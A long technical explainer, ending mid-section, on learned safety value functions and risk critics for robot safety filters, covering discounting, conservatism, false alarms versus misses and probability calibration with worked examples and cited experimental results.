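# Learned safety value functions for robot policies: calibration, conservatism and the cost of false alarms

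## How a learned safety value decides whether a robot may act

A safety filter is software that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. The controller, called the task policy, tries to do a job such as driving to a shelf or lifting a block. Many times a second it proposes an action, which the filter allows, changes or replaces. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) divide this work into monitoring and intervention. They argue that every such filter relies, explicitly or not, on a backup policy, a fallback controller that can take over when the task policy's action looks dangerous.

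Many recent filters monitor the robot with a learned safety value function, a neural network that scores how close the robot is to a failure it can no longer avoid. Engineers can compute this score exactly for small systems, but Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous state variables. A robot arm that works from camera images far exceeds that limit, so researchers train a network to approximate the score.

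If an approximate score is too high, the filter lets the robot run into a failure, and if it is too low, the filter blocks safe actions and makes the robot less useful or even useless. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot that never moves will not drive into anything but may leave its buyers dissatisfied. They also describe prototype self-driving cars that took the motorway off-ramp because they could not find a safe way to merge.

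### From failures to a safety value

Designers first define a failure set, which contains all the states that count as failures, such as a collision or a spill. A state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. A margin function then gives each state a number, negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. For collisions, the usual choice is the distance to the nearest obstacle, which becomes negative when the robot overlaps it.

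The margin describes only the present moment. A drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it has a positive margin until impact. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) calls such a state irrecoverable because it is not yet unsafe, but every sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state.

The safety value accounts for these states. It is the lowest margin the robot will meet from a given state onwards if it takes the best possible actions to stay safe. A negative value means that no action can now prevent failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, state the rule that defines it, the undiscounted safety Bellman equation:

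V(s) = min{ margin(s), max over actions a of V(next state after a) }

The right-hand side sets the value of the current state to the lower of the current margin and the highest value among the states that the possible actions lead to. Where the motion is uncertain, Hsu and colleagues add a second minimum inside the maximum, over disturbances such as wind, so that the value is computed for the worst disturbance.

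The equation comes from control theory. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy et al., 2019) connected it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and error. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the current reward to the value of what follows, so a good stretch can make up for a bad moment. The safety equation takes a minimum instead, so a single dip below zero makes the result negative, however well the rest of the run goes. Learned versions usually add a discount factor so that training converges, which changes the value somewhat.

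### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart rolls towards a wall and can brake at no more than 2 m/s². The margin is the gap to the wall in metres, which is negative past the wall's face. The cart needs v²/(2 × 2) metres to stop from speed v, or 0.25 m at 1 m/s and 1.00 m at 2 m/s. Full braking is the safest action everywhere, so the safety value is the gap minus the stopping distance.

When the cart is 0.80 m from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s, its margin is 0.80 but its safety value is −0.20. Even under full braking, it hits the wall about half a second later at roughly 0.9 m/s. If the calculation lets the cart keep braking past the wall, the margins at quarter-second intervals are 0.80, 0.36, 0.05, −0.14 and −0.20. The Bellman equation works backwards from the last state, whose value is −0.20, and each earlier state takes that value because its own margin is higher. Adding the five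 margins would instead give about +0.9, a positive total despite the crash.

If the cart is instead 0.50 m from the wall, moving at 1 m/s, and the task policy proposes coasting for 0.1 s, the cart would end up 0.40 m from the wall. Its safety value there would be +0.15, meaning it could still stop 0.15 m short of the wall. A filter that refuses actions only when the value is zero or below would accept this one, but a filter that requires a value above 0.20 would refuse it, which is a false alarm. The earlier cart, which could not stop in time, was twice as far from the wall, so a filter based on distance alone would have wrongly rated it the safer of the two.

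| Speed after the action | Gap | Stopping distance | Safety value | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.80 m | 1.00 m | −0.20 | refuse | refuse |
| 1 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.25 m | +0.15 | accept | refuse |
| 2 m/s | 1.50 m | 1.00 m | +0.50 | accept | accept |

### The switching rule

The filter in this example follows the rule that Nakamura and colleagues use. It predicts the state that the task policy's action would lead to and looks up that state's safety value. If the value is above the threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes the action that leads to the highest safety value.

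With an exact value function and a threshold at zero, this rule gives what Hsu and colleagues call a "perfect" safety filter. It overrides only actions that would take the robot out of the largest region in which it can stay safe. The backup policy can always keep the robot safe, because the check one step earlier ensured this. The filter doesn't depend on the task, so the same filter works with any task policy.

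In practice the threshold is rarely zero. Nakamura and colleagues set it at 0.4 in simulated manipulation and 0.3 on a real arm, and explain that practitioners add such a buffer to cover numerical errors and delays. These numbers are on the scale of a trained classifier and are not distances. With the buffer, every safe action whose predicted value falls between zero and the threshold becomes a false alarm. For the cart, a threshold of 0.20 adds 20 cm of stopping distance at every speed. Whether that is too much depends on how far off the learned value is, which can't be determined from the value alone.

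### Filters that work from camera images

The cart's state is two numbers, but nobody can write down the full state of a robot handling a bag of sweets, because that would include the position of every sweet. Recent filters therefore use a world model, a learned model that encodes camera images and other readings into a compact internal code, called the latent, and predicts what an action will lead to. In one simulation by Nakamura and colleagues, the latent is a list of 544 numbers.

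The rest of the construction stays the same. People or a simulator label the recorded observations as failed or not failed, and a classifier trained on the latents supplies the margin. A second network then learns the safety value from runs that the world model generates, so training it requires no further spills by the real robot. The world model's own training data must include some failures, though. The 1,300 recorded runs with the bag included 150 in which the arm spilled the bag's contents.

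One of these simulated tasks shows how margin and value differ when the failure is not a collision. The arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them, though it could touch and tilt them. In a sequence of actions known to be unsafe, the failure classifier flagged only the last image, at step 28, when the red blocks lay on the table. The safety value turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. For those 14 steps, the value was negative although the margin did not yet indicate failure, as with the cart at 0.80 m.

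Such a filter depends on accurate predictions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that an inaccurate predicted future can make an unsafe action look acceptable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a world model whose training data never showed a simulated car entering one particular obstacle. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot instead.

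### Risk critics

Not every filter uses a safety value. A common alternative is the risk critic, a learned estimate of the probability that an action leads to failure if the robot then follows a given policy. *Recovery RL* (2020) trains one with the rule

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · expected Q(next state, next action)

Here c is 1 if the robot is violating a constraint and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount factor below 1. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) pairs a similar critic with a threshold. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) still uses the same definition for a robot that learns to insert a USB plug, but its filter also switches to the backup policy when there is too little evidence for the critic's estimate. The filter can therefore also refuse a safe action because the action is unfamiliar.

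A risk critic gives higher scores to more dangerous situations, the reverse of a safety value. More importantly, it estimates the risk under the policy it was trained on, while a safety value assumes the robot will act as safely as it can. Suppose the cart is 1.50 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and its policy never brakes harder than 1 m/s². It needs at least 2 m to stop, so it will hit the wall, and a risk critic trained on that policy should give a high risk score. The safety value is +0.50, because harder braking would still prevent the crash. A filter that rejects actions based on the critic's score therefore intervenes earlier than necessary. The training signals also differ. Risk critics learn from violations, which are yes-or-no events and may be rare, and Hsu and colleagues report that such critics tend to learn slowly. A safety value is trained on a margin, which also carries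 information about near misses.

Nakamura and colleagues compared the two on the block task from 50 starting positions. They trained the risk critic on a policy that minimises risk, so it is closer to a safety value than the slow-braking example suggests.

| Filter | Success | Red block toppled | Incompletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.10 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
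| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Safety value, threshold 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

An incompletion is an episode that ends with neither a failure nor a finished task. Halving the critic's threshold prevented three topplings in 50 runs but reduced successes by 30. This is strong evidence that a risk critic can be very sensitive to its threshold, but weaker evidence that a safety value is not, because the table has only one threshold for the safety value. The stricter critic and the safety value differ mainly in how many jobs the robot finished, since their toppling counts are only one apart.

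### Four outcomes and how to count them

Every decision of a filter has one of four outcomes.

| | The action was safe | The action was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Filter accepts | correct acceptance | miss |
| Filter refuses | false alarm | correct refusal |

The same table applies when a system judges a whole run or a written instruction. The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that the filter refuses, and the miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that it accepts. The false alarm rate is the natural measure of a filter's conservatism, which is its tendency to refuse safe actions.

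A single accuracy score can hide the balance between the two errors. Nakamura and colleagues tested their image-based filter on a simulated car for which they could compute the exact safety value, and compared it with a filter that knew the car's true position. Their F1 scores, which combine both kinds of error, were almost the same, at 0.984 and 0.987. But the image-based filter was more cautious. The underlying shares give it a false alarm rate of about 2.7% and a miss rate of about 1.4%, compared with about 1% and 5% for the other filter.

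Whether an action counts as safe depends on the backup policy. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) labels an action as a hazard if the paper's own backup policy cannot recover after it. A better backup policy would make some of those actions safe, and refusing them would then count as a false alarm.

The intervention rate is the share of time steps or episodes in which the filter overrides the task policy. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, measured its complement, the share of steps on which the task policy stayed in control. Their simulated robot had to get down a narrow hallway past a fast obstacle, with a side pocket to hide in. One filter checked only whether the robot could follow the task policy for a single step and then retreat safely to the pocket. It intervened on 44.7% of steps,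 and the robot never reached its goal. Another filter, called gatekeeper, also checked whether the robot could retreat safely later. It intervened on 12.5% of steps, and the robot got through. The first filter's extra overrides were needless here, but an intervention rate alone cannot establish that, because a reckless task policy needs frequent overrides.

Published error rates are hard to compare because papers differ on which class is "positive". Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, define a false positive as a state that the value function wrongly calls safe, which is a miss. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows the same convention, so its false-positive rates of 12.5% to 25.7% on three tasks are miss rates. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety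 Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), a false positive is a safe state labelled unsafe, which is a false alarm. To avoid this ambiguity, every figure from here on is labelled "false alarm" or "miss", whatever its source called it.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

A predicted probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens, so about one in ten actions with a predicted risk of 10% should end in failure. Calibrating a threshold means setting it on held-out data so that one kind of error stays below a stated rate. Shithil and Liu use the term in both senses, for uncertainty estimates that match reality better and for thresholds fitted to held-out data.

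Neither property implies the other. If every risk score is halved, the scores no longer match the frequencies, but resetting the threshold for the halved scores gives exactly the same decisions as before. Conversely, if one action in five is unsafe and a critic gives every action a risk of 20%, its probabilities are right on average, but it is useless as a filter because any threshold accepts every action or refuses every action. A safety value is not a probability, so it can be calibrated in the first sense only after a further step converts it into one.

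Calibrating a threshold usually limits how often the filter misses a hazard, but not how often it raises a false alarm. Mootz and colleagues prove a bound on misses that holds for any classifier, even a badly trained one, assuming that new hazards resemble those used to set the threshold. A worse classifier typically meets the same bound by refusing more safe actions, and a filter that refuses every action also meets it.

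## How training makes the value too optimistic or too cautious

A trained network never reproduces the safety value exactly. Most sources of error push the estimate in a known direction, either up, which makes misses more likely, or down, which makes false alarms more likely. Engineers can therefore often trace a filter's conservatism to a particular step in its training. The latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues is a useful example because they tested it both on a simulated car with an exact solution and on a real arm.

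### From labelled images to a trained value

Once they have a world model, Nakamura and colleagues train a margin classifier on its latents. The training loss penalises a safe image that scores below a small positive constant δ and a failed image that scores above −δ. Beyond those limits the penalty is zero, so the margin need not grow with the distance from failure, unlike the cart's gap. They also squash the output into the range from −1 to +1, which gives all clearly safe states nearly the same margin. For the bag of sweets, the lead author spent about two and a half hours marking the first failed frame in each of 1,300 runs.

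A reinforcement learning algorithm then learns the safety value inside the world model. It encodes a recorded image, has the model predict where a series of actions leads, and after each step moves the estimated value towards a target:

target = (1 − γ) · margin + γ · min{ margin, max over actions of V(next latent) }

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. In the car experiment, each imagined run lasted only 25 steps because longer runs might drift away from anything in the recordings. The car has three possible actions, so a form of Q-learning scores each one and picks the highest. An arm has infinitely many possible actions, so the researchers use an actor-critic method for it. The critic network learns the value, and the actor network learns to propose the action with the highest value. The actor then serves as the backup policy.

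### What discounting does to the value

Without a discount, the equation can have wrong solutions. For a robot that stands still with a margin of +1, the equation becomes V = min{1, V}. Every number up to 1 satisfies this, including negative ones that would make the filter treat a harmless state as unsafe. With any discount factor γ below 1, the only solution is V = 1. In general, discounting shrinks the remaining error with each round of updates, so training converges to a single value function, as the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Fisac and colleagues introduced the discounted equation for that reason.

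Discounting makes the value too optimistic. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step (*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). An episode that ends before the crash counts as safe, so a distant crash lowers the value less than a near one.

Suppose the margin is +1 until a failure that the robot can no longer avoid, n steps ahead, where the margin drops to −1. The true safety value is −1 all along. The discounted value is also −1 at the failure itself, but one step earlier it is (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ. Two steps earlier it is (1 − γ) + γ(1 − 2γ) = 1 − 2γ², and n steps earlier it is

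V = 1 − 2γⁿ

The value is positive when γⁿ is below one half, where n is the number of steps before the failure. At γ = 0.98, the value is −0.006 at 34 steps before the failure and +0.014 at 35 steps, so a filter with its threshold at zero rejects the first state and accepts the second.

| γ | Steps before failure at which the value turns positive | Time at 15 decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
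| 0.90 | 7 | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.98 | 35 | 2.3 seconds |
| 0.99 | 69 | 4.6 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 | 7.7 minutes |

These figures assume that the margin at failure is as far below zero as the safe margin is above it. If the margin drops only to −0.1 on impact, the value n steps before the crash is 1 − 1.1γⁿ, which at γ = 0.98 is still positive five steps before the crash. A designer whose margin records a crash as only a slight overlap with an obstacle therefore gets much less warning than the table shows.

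An exact discounted value errs only by being too optimistic. The safety value is the lowest margin from now on, so it can never exceed the current margin. The discounted equation mixes some of the current margin into the value at every step, which can raise the value but never lower it. Every state with a positive safety value therefore keeps a positive discounted value, so a filter with its threshold at zero misses some hazards but raises no false alarms.

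Raising the threshold catches more states that lead to failure, but it also creates false alarms. At γ = 0.98, a state 60 steps before an unavoidable failure scores +0.40. A robot driving safely along a corridor with a constant margin of 0.30 scores 0.30, because no lower margin lies ahead to reduce its score. A threshold of 0.41 rejects both, and a threshold of 0.35 rejects only the safe robot. No threshold can accept the safe robot and reject the state that leads to failure, because discounting gives the failing state the higher score.

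Discounting can also make a value too cautious. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues study tasks in which the robot must reach a target as well as stay safe, and an episode that ends early counts as a failure to reach it. They prove that the discounted value for these tasks labels too few states as safe, and they contrast this with the pure safety problem, which has no such guarantee.

### Getting closer to the undiscounted value

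One remedy is to set γ very close to 1. Nakamura and colleagues use 0.9999, so discounting hardly affects their results. But training can then be slow, because a full round of updates is only guaranteed to shrink the largest error by the factor γ. Halving that error may take about 35 rounds at γ = 0.98 and nearly 7,000 at 0.9999, the same as the numbers of steps in the table. Many researchers therefore start with a lower γ and raise it towards 1 during training.

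Another remedy is to discount the margins themselves. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) multiplies a margin t steps ahead by γᵗ. A positive multiplier can't change a sign, so the value has the right sign for every γ below 1. The paper develops this value for tasks with a target and uses it to let one small drone overtake another. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) proves that a convergent update can produce such a value, and argues that the same holds for avoiding failures.

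In the worked example, the state 35 steps before the failure would now score −0.49 instead of +0.014. In a pure avoidance problem without a time limit, however, the new form scores every safe state exactly zero, because the discount shrinks a positive margin far enough ahead to almost zero. The score therefore no longer separates a comfortable state from a marginal one. A failure 200 steps away scores only −0.018, so a small learning error could cause it to be missed. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) avoids the discount by working backwards over a fixed number of steps, but the value then covers only failures within that period.

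Discounting is one reason distant failures fail to register. Another is that the target above looks only one step ahead, so each update carries information about a failure back by only one step. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces this target with the worst margin over a randomly chosen number of steps, 100 on average. It also includes the current value estimate at the end of that stretch, with a probability that falls as the stretch gets longer. The paper compares the two approaches on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, scoring the safety of its existing walking policy rather than that of the best possible policy.

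| Share of unsafe states called safe (misses) | Flat ground | Rough ground | Thrown balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, γ raised from 0.90 to 0.99 | 49% | 60% | 60% |
| One step, no discount | 47% | 60% | 60% |
| Many steps | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% |

The middle row shows that removing the discount barely helped. Most of the misses came from slow learning, at least within the 2,000 training steps each method received. The gap was smaller on the real robot, where the one-step method missed 45% of unsafe states on flat ground and 72% with thrown balls, compared with 20% and 31% for the new method. Chen and colleagues' main results include misses but not false alarms, so some of the gain could have come from greater caution.

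### Noisy maxima and weak backups

The target contains a maximum over actions, and the maximum of several noisy estimates is too high on average. Suppose three actions all have a true value of −0.05, and each estimate is off by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance. At least one error is positive in seven cases out of eight, so the average maximum is +0.025, and a state where failure is unavoidable looks safe. The safety equation limits this error because the target can never exceed the current margin. Double Q-learning, which Nakamura and colleagues used for the car, reduces it further by having one network choose the action and another score it. An actor can reintroduce the error because it searches for actions with high scores, whether or not those scores are right.

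A weak backup policy makes the value too cautious. If the actor has not found the best escape, the training target uses the value of a worse one, and the filter classes recoverable states as lost. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) states that the safe set of any particular policy lies inside the largest possible safe set. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) makes the equivalent point about unsafe states. The states from which a learned backup fails include all those from which failure is unavoidable, and possibly more. Refusing an action that leads to one of the extra states is a false alarm only when judged against a better backup than the robot has.

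The car experiment shows how such errors add up. The simulated car drives at 1 m/s in an area two metres wide with a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m in the middle, and it can only steer left, steer right or go straight. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 2,000 runs of random steering, recorded as images with the car's heading. The error rates given earlier for the filter based on this model, and for the one that knew the car's true position, come from the shares below. Both filters used the same learning algorithm.

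| Share of all states | Filter using images | Filter using true position |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, accepted | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| Safe, refused (false alarm) | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Unsafe, refused | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Unsafe, accepted (miss) | 0.3% | 1.1% |

The car crosses the area in about 40 steps, so discounting at γ = 0.9999 can explain very few of the misses by the filter that knew the true position. Those misses must come mostly from the value network. Nakamura and colleagues attribute any loss of quality between the two filters to the world model. Here, the world model more than doubled the false alarms and cut the misses by almost three quarters.

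They also tested the two backup policies, starting from 250 states in which the exact controller stays safe. The image-based backup avoided the obstacle from 240 of these states, and the other backup from 246. The learned backups failed in the remaining states even though the robot could have avoided the obstacle.

### Gaps in the data

Missing data can make the value too cautious or too optimistic, depending on what is missing. Nakamura and colleagues retrained the car's filter on recordings in which the car only went straight or turned left. The new filter had no evidence that a right turn could avoid the obstacle, so it raised false alarms in states where the car needed one. Nakamura and colleagues show this as a map of the unsafe region and give no error rates. Seo and colleagues' data lacked a failure, because the recordings never showed their car entering one obstacle, and the result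 was a miss.

A value network trained only on recordings can also become too optimistic. The maximum in its training target covers every action in a state, including actions that nobody tried there. The recordings contain no outcomes to correct the network's estimates for those untried actions, and the maximum picks out the estimates that are too high.

Researchers counter excessive optimism with deliberately pessimistic losses. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) brought this idea to robot safety in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, where they trained a risk critic to overestimate danger. This let them prove an upper bound on the likelihood of a catastrophic failure at every round of training. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) points out that the critic is conservative only on average, so it can still underestimate the risk in a particular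 state.

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, apply pessimism to a related kind of filter. A control barrier function is a score that is positive in safe states, together with a limit on how fast it may fall. The filter executes the action closest to the task policy's proposal that respects the limit. In training, their method takes each safe state in the recordings, samples random actions, and predicts where each would lead. It then adds a penalty that grows with the highest scores among the predicted states:

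penalty = w · average over safe states of τ · ln Σ exp(B(predicted state) / τ)

Here B is the barrier score, the sum runs over the sampled actions, w sets the strength of the penalty, and τ sets how closely the expression approximates the highest score. The other loss terms still raise scores in recorded safe states, so the penalty mainly lowers the scores of unfamiliar states.

In a simulated navigation task with camera images, the pessimistic filter prevented more collisions than an ordinary barrier function and also completed more runs, although its extra caution would be expected to reduce completion. Averaged over three task controllers, the robot reached its goal in 79.3% of runs and collided in 1.3% with the pessimistic filter, compared with 60.0% and 14.0% with the ordinary one. This is probably because the ordinary function overestimated safety in some unfamiliar states and underestimated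 it in others, while the pessimistic one kept the robot in states where its scores were reliable. When the robot's position was known directly, there were no collisions with either filter, and pessimism made almost no difference to the success rate.

Comparing success rates alone exaggerates how much the pessimistic filter hurt performance. One task policy, trained to imitate the recorded runs, reached the goal in 98% of runs without a filter and 86% with the pessimistic one. But the unfiltered policy also collided in 36% of its runs, so at most 64% of them reached the goal without a collision. With the filter, all of the successful runs were collision-free.

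Too much pessimism can lower a policy's reward. Tabbara and Sibai also tested FISOR, an offline method that learns a safety value and then trains a complete policy to stay in the safe region. On a simulated swimmer with a speed limit, FISOR had a safety cost of 0.01 and a reward of −0.08, while the best pairing of a policy with Tabbara and Sibai's own filter had a cost of 0.03 and a reward of 0.45. The filter of Seo and colleagues instead adds unfamiliar latents to the failure set.

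### The first risk critics and their successors

Unlike most current filters, the risk critics of 2020 were meant to limit failures while a robot was still learning its task. *Learning to be Safe* introduced SQRL, which trains the critic beforehand and then uses it while the robot learns a new task. In one simulated test, every method learned to do the task well, but only SQRL did so safely, with a fall rate of 1%. *Recovery RL* separated the task policy from a recovery policy that takes over when the risk is high, much as filters do now. *Recovery RL* reports that this method traded violations against successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than earlier methods in simulation, and three times more efficiently on a physical robot.

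Several other approaches have largely replaced risk critics. An overview by Rao and colleagues calls the separately trained, task-independent safety filter the dominant approach among control-theoretic methods. Other methods use world models or generative models to learn the largest safe region from recordings, then steer the task policy to stay within it. Rao and colleagues train one policy for both task and safety. They object that switching filters intervene only near the boundary of the safe set, which makes the robot jitter when the task policy keeps pushing toward that boundary. Risk critics are still used as a standard comparison and in newer methods such as SEVI.

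Nakamura and colleagues compared SQRL, a risk critic, with the safety value in a block-lifting test. Both used the same world model, failure classifier and type of learning algorithm, so the main difference was the training target. SQRL left most runs unfinished when its threshold was lowered from 0.10 to 0.05.

If motion is predictable and the robot acts to minimise risk, an exact risk critic would give a safe state a risk of zero and a state n steps before an unavoidable failure a risk of γⁿ. At γ = 0.98, a threshold of 0.10 would catch failures up to 113 steps away and a threshold of 0.05 would catch them up to 148 steps away, and neither would refuse a safe action. The trained critic must therefore have given many workable states a risk between 0.05 and 0.10, either through learning errors or because the world model's predictions are partly random. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate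 Reachability on Ego-vision* found a similar weakness in SQRL on a system with the same physics as the cart. SQRL identified most of the safe states correctly, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

The safety value also had errors, since a block still toppled in one in five runs. Because γ was 0.9999, those failures came from the learned model, value or backup, not from discounting.

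### A weak and a strong task policy

A filter that corrects a bad policy may still interfere with a good one. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with the open bag of Skittles, using the same filter throughout. They first let a person steer the arm. The filter blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end of the bag and slowed a side-to-side movement without stopping it. When the person held the bag by its open end, the filter didn't intervene.

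They then trained two task policies on 100 demonstrations each. For the weak policy, the demonstrator lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside, so the policy learned a grasp that spills an unsealed bag. For the strong policy, the demonstrator lifted an open bag by the middle without spilling. They recorded 15 runs of each policy with the filter and 15 without.

| Task policy | Runs with a spill, no filter | Runs with a spill, filter |
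|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Strong | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The filter also made the weak policy's spills smaller. The arm often lost about 85% of the bag's contents without the filter, but with it, three of the four spills were a single sweet and the fourth was 24% of the bag. The strong policy lifted the bag in all 15 runs with the filter, and its one spill, with or without the filter, was a single sweet.

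Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the filter is not overly conservative, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it prevents spills. A filter that blocks no runs out of 15 could still have a true blocking rate as high as about 18%, at the 95% confidence level. The researchers also counted only runs in which the arm had grasped the bag, so any grasp that the filter prevented would not appear in the results.

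In a last test, the arm replayed a recorded movement known to cause a spill, with bags and backgrounds missing from the training data. The filter prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With the classic M&M's, it began to override the movement before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as bags, but that the world model had never learned how stiffer bags move.

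## Turning a safety score into a failure probability

A safety value is not a probability, so a filter cannot use it alone to refuse every action with more than a 10% chance of failure. For the cart, a value of +0.15 means that full braking would stop it 15 cm short of the wall. The chance of a crash at that value depends on how much the stopping distance varies from run to run. If the brakes always perform exactly as modelled, the chance is zero. If the stopping distance is normally distributed, the chance is about 0.1% with a standard deviation of 5 cm and about 23% with a standard deviation of 20 cm.

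A learned value is even harder to interpret, because its scale depends on how the margin classifier was trained. *EigenSafe* (2025), which studies robots whose motion is partly random, points out that value functions and barrier scores do not inherently correspond to the probability of staying safe. It argues that uncalibrated scores can make a robot overly cautious and reduce its performance for no benefit.

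*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary value function is a probability in one special case. If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the robot always follows the same policy, the expected reward is the probability of success. A safety value can't be read this way because it is the lowest margin under the best possible actions, not an average over outcomes. A risk critic's score is closer to a probability of failure, but discounting lowers it. At γ = 0.98, a certain failure 35 steps ahead gets a score of only 0.49.

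### What "70% likely to fail" must specify

A failure probability needs a time horizon. A robot with a 1% chance of failing at each step has about a 10% chance of failing within 10 steps and a 63% chance within 100. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) therefore predicts the probability that a robot will be safe a fixed number of steps from now, given its recent camera images.

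The probability also depends on the policy that acts afterwards, as with the cart whose policy braked too gently to stop. Mao and colleagues predict safety under a single controller that their method cannot modify. A safety filter changes the policy by overriding some of the actions that used to cause failures. A correct risk estimate of 70% under the task policy is therefore the probability of failure without the filter.

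Finally, 70% is a frequency, so it depends on which situations are counted. Mao and colleagues resample their training data so that half the examples are unsafe, which helps a network learn about rare failures but distorts its probabilities. Suppose 12% of situations lead to failure when the robot is in use. A network that learned the balanced data perfectly would give a score of about 45% to a situation with a true risk of 10%. Mao and colleagues correct their scores afterwards using held-out data.

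### Measuring and correcting the error

A reliability diagram compares predicted risks with observed failure rates. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot each bin's failure rate against its average predicted risk. If the critic is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the critic overstates the risk, which causes false alarms at a fixed cut-off, and points above it mean the critic understates the risk.

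The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |average predicted risk − observed failure rate|

An ECE of 0.05 means the predicted risks differ from the observed failure rates by five percentage points on average. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (predicted risk − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues split it into a calibration error and a second part that is small when the predictions separate cases that almost always fail from cases that almost never do.

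A constant predictor is a useful baseline for both measures. It gives every case the average failure rate r, like the earlier critic that rated every action at 20%, and has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of r(1 − r).

Temperature scaling is a simple correction. It converts a risk p into log-odds, divides them by a number T fitted on held-out data, and converts the result back:

corrected risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−log(p / (1 − p)) / T))

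With T = 2, a risk of 90% becomes 75% and a risk of 2% becomes 12.5%. The order of the scores stays the same, but a filter with a 10% cut-off would now block the action originally scored at 2%. Correcting overconfidence this way can create false alarms among low-risk actions. Platt scaling fits a shift as well as a slope, so it can lower all the risks together.

### A critic that overstates risk threefold

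In this invented example, a critic scores 1,000 proposed actions. It always gives riskier actions higher scores, but each score is three times the action's true failure rate.

| True failure rate | Critic's score | Actions | Failures if executed | 10% cut-off on the critic's score | 10% cut-off on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 500 | 5 | accept | accept |
| 2% | 6% | 200 | 4 | accept | accept |
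| 5% | 15% | 200 | 10 | refuse | accept |
| 8% | 24% | 50 | 4 | refuse | accept |
| 30% | 90% | 50 | 15 | refuse | refuse |

With the critic's scores, the filter refuses 300 actions, of which 271 would have been safe, a false alarm rate of 28%. With the true rates, it would refuse 50 actions, 35 of them safe, a false alarm rate of 3.6%. The overstated scores also reduce the misses from 23 to 9, because a 10% cut-off on tripled scores is equivalent to a 3.3% cut-off on the true rates. Preventing 14 more failures might justify 236 more false alarms, but the engineer who set the cut-off at 10% did not intend that trade-off.

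Raising the cut-off to 30% would restore the intended decisions without changing the critic. Correct probabilities matter most when the cut-off is based on something other than the data, such as how bad a failure is compared with a false alarm.

Temperature scaling cannot fix this critic because it keeps every score above 50% above 50%, so it can't bring 90% down to 30%. Platt scaling can do better because it also shifts the scores. If we set its slope and shift to match the true rates of the lowest and highest groups, the three groups in between get 1.6%, 3.1% and 4.5%. Those risks are too low, but every decision at the 10% cut-off is right.

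The critic's ranking is perfect, but its Brier score of 0.054 is worse than the 0.037 that a constant prediction of 3.8% would score. Dividing the critic's scores by three lowers its Brier score to 0.033.

### Why a low average error can mislead

When failures are rare, a predictor can achieve a low ECE by giving every case a low risk. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured this on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with a VLA policy that succeeded in about 91% of runs. Their method scores how closely a run resembles successful demonstrations, then uses Platt scaling to turn the score into a probability of success. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the success rate in the calibration data.

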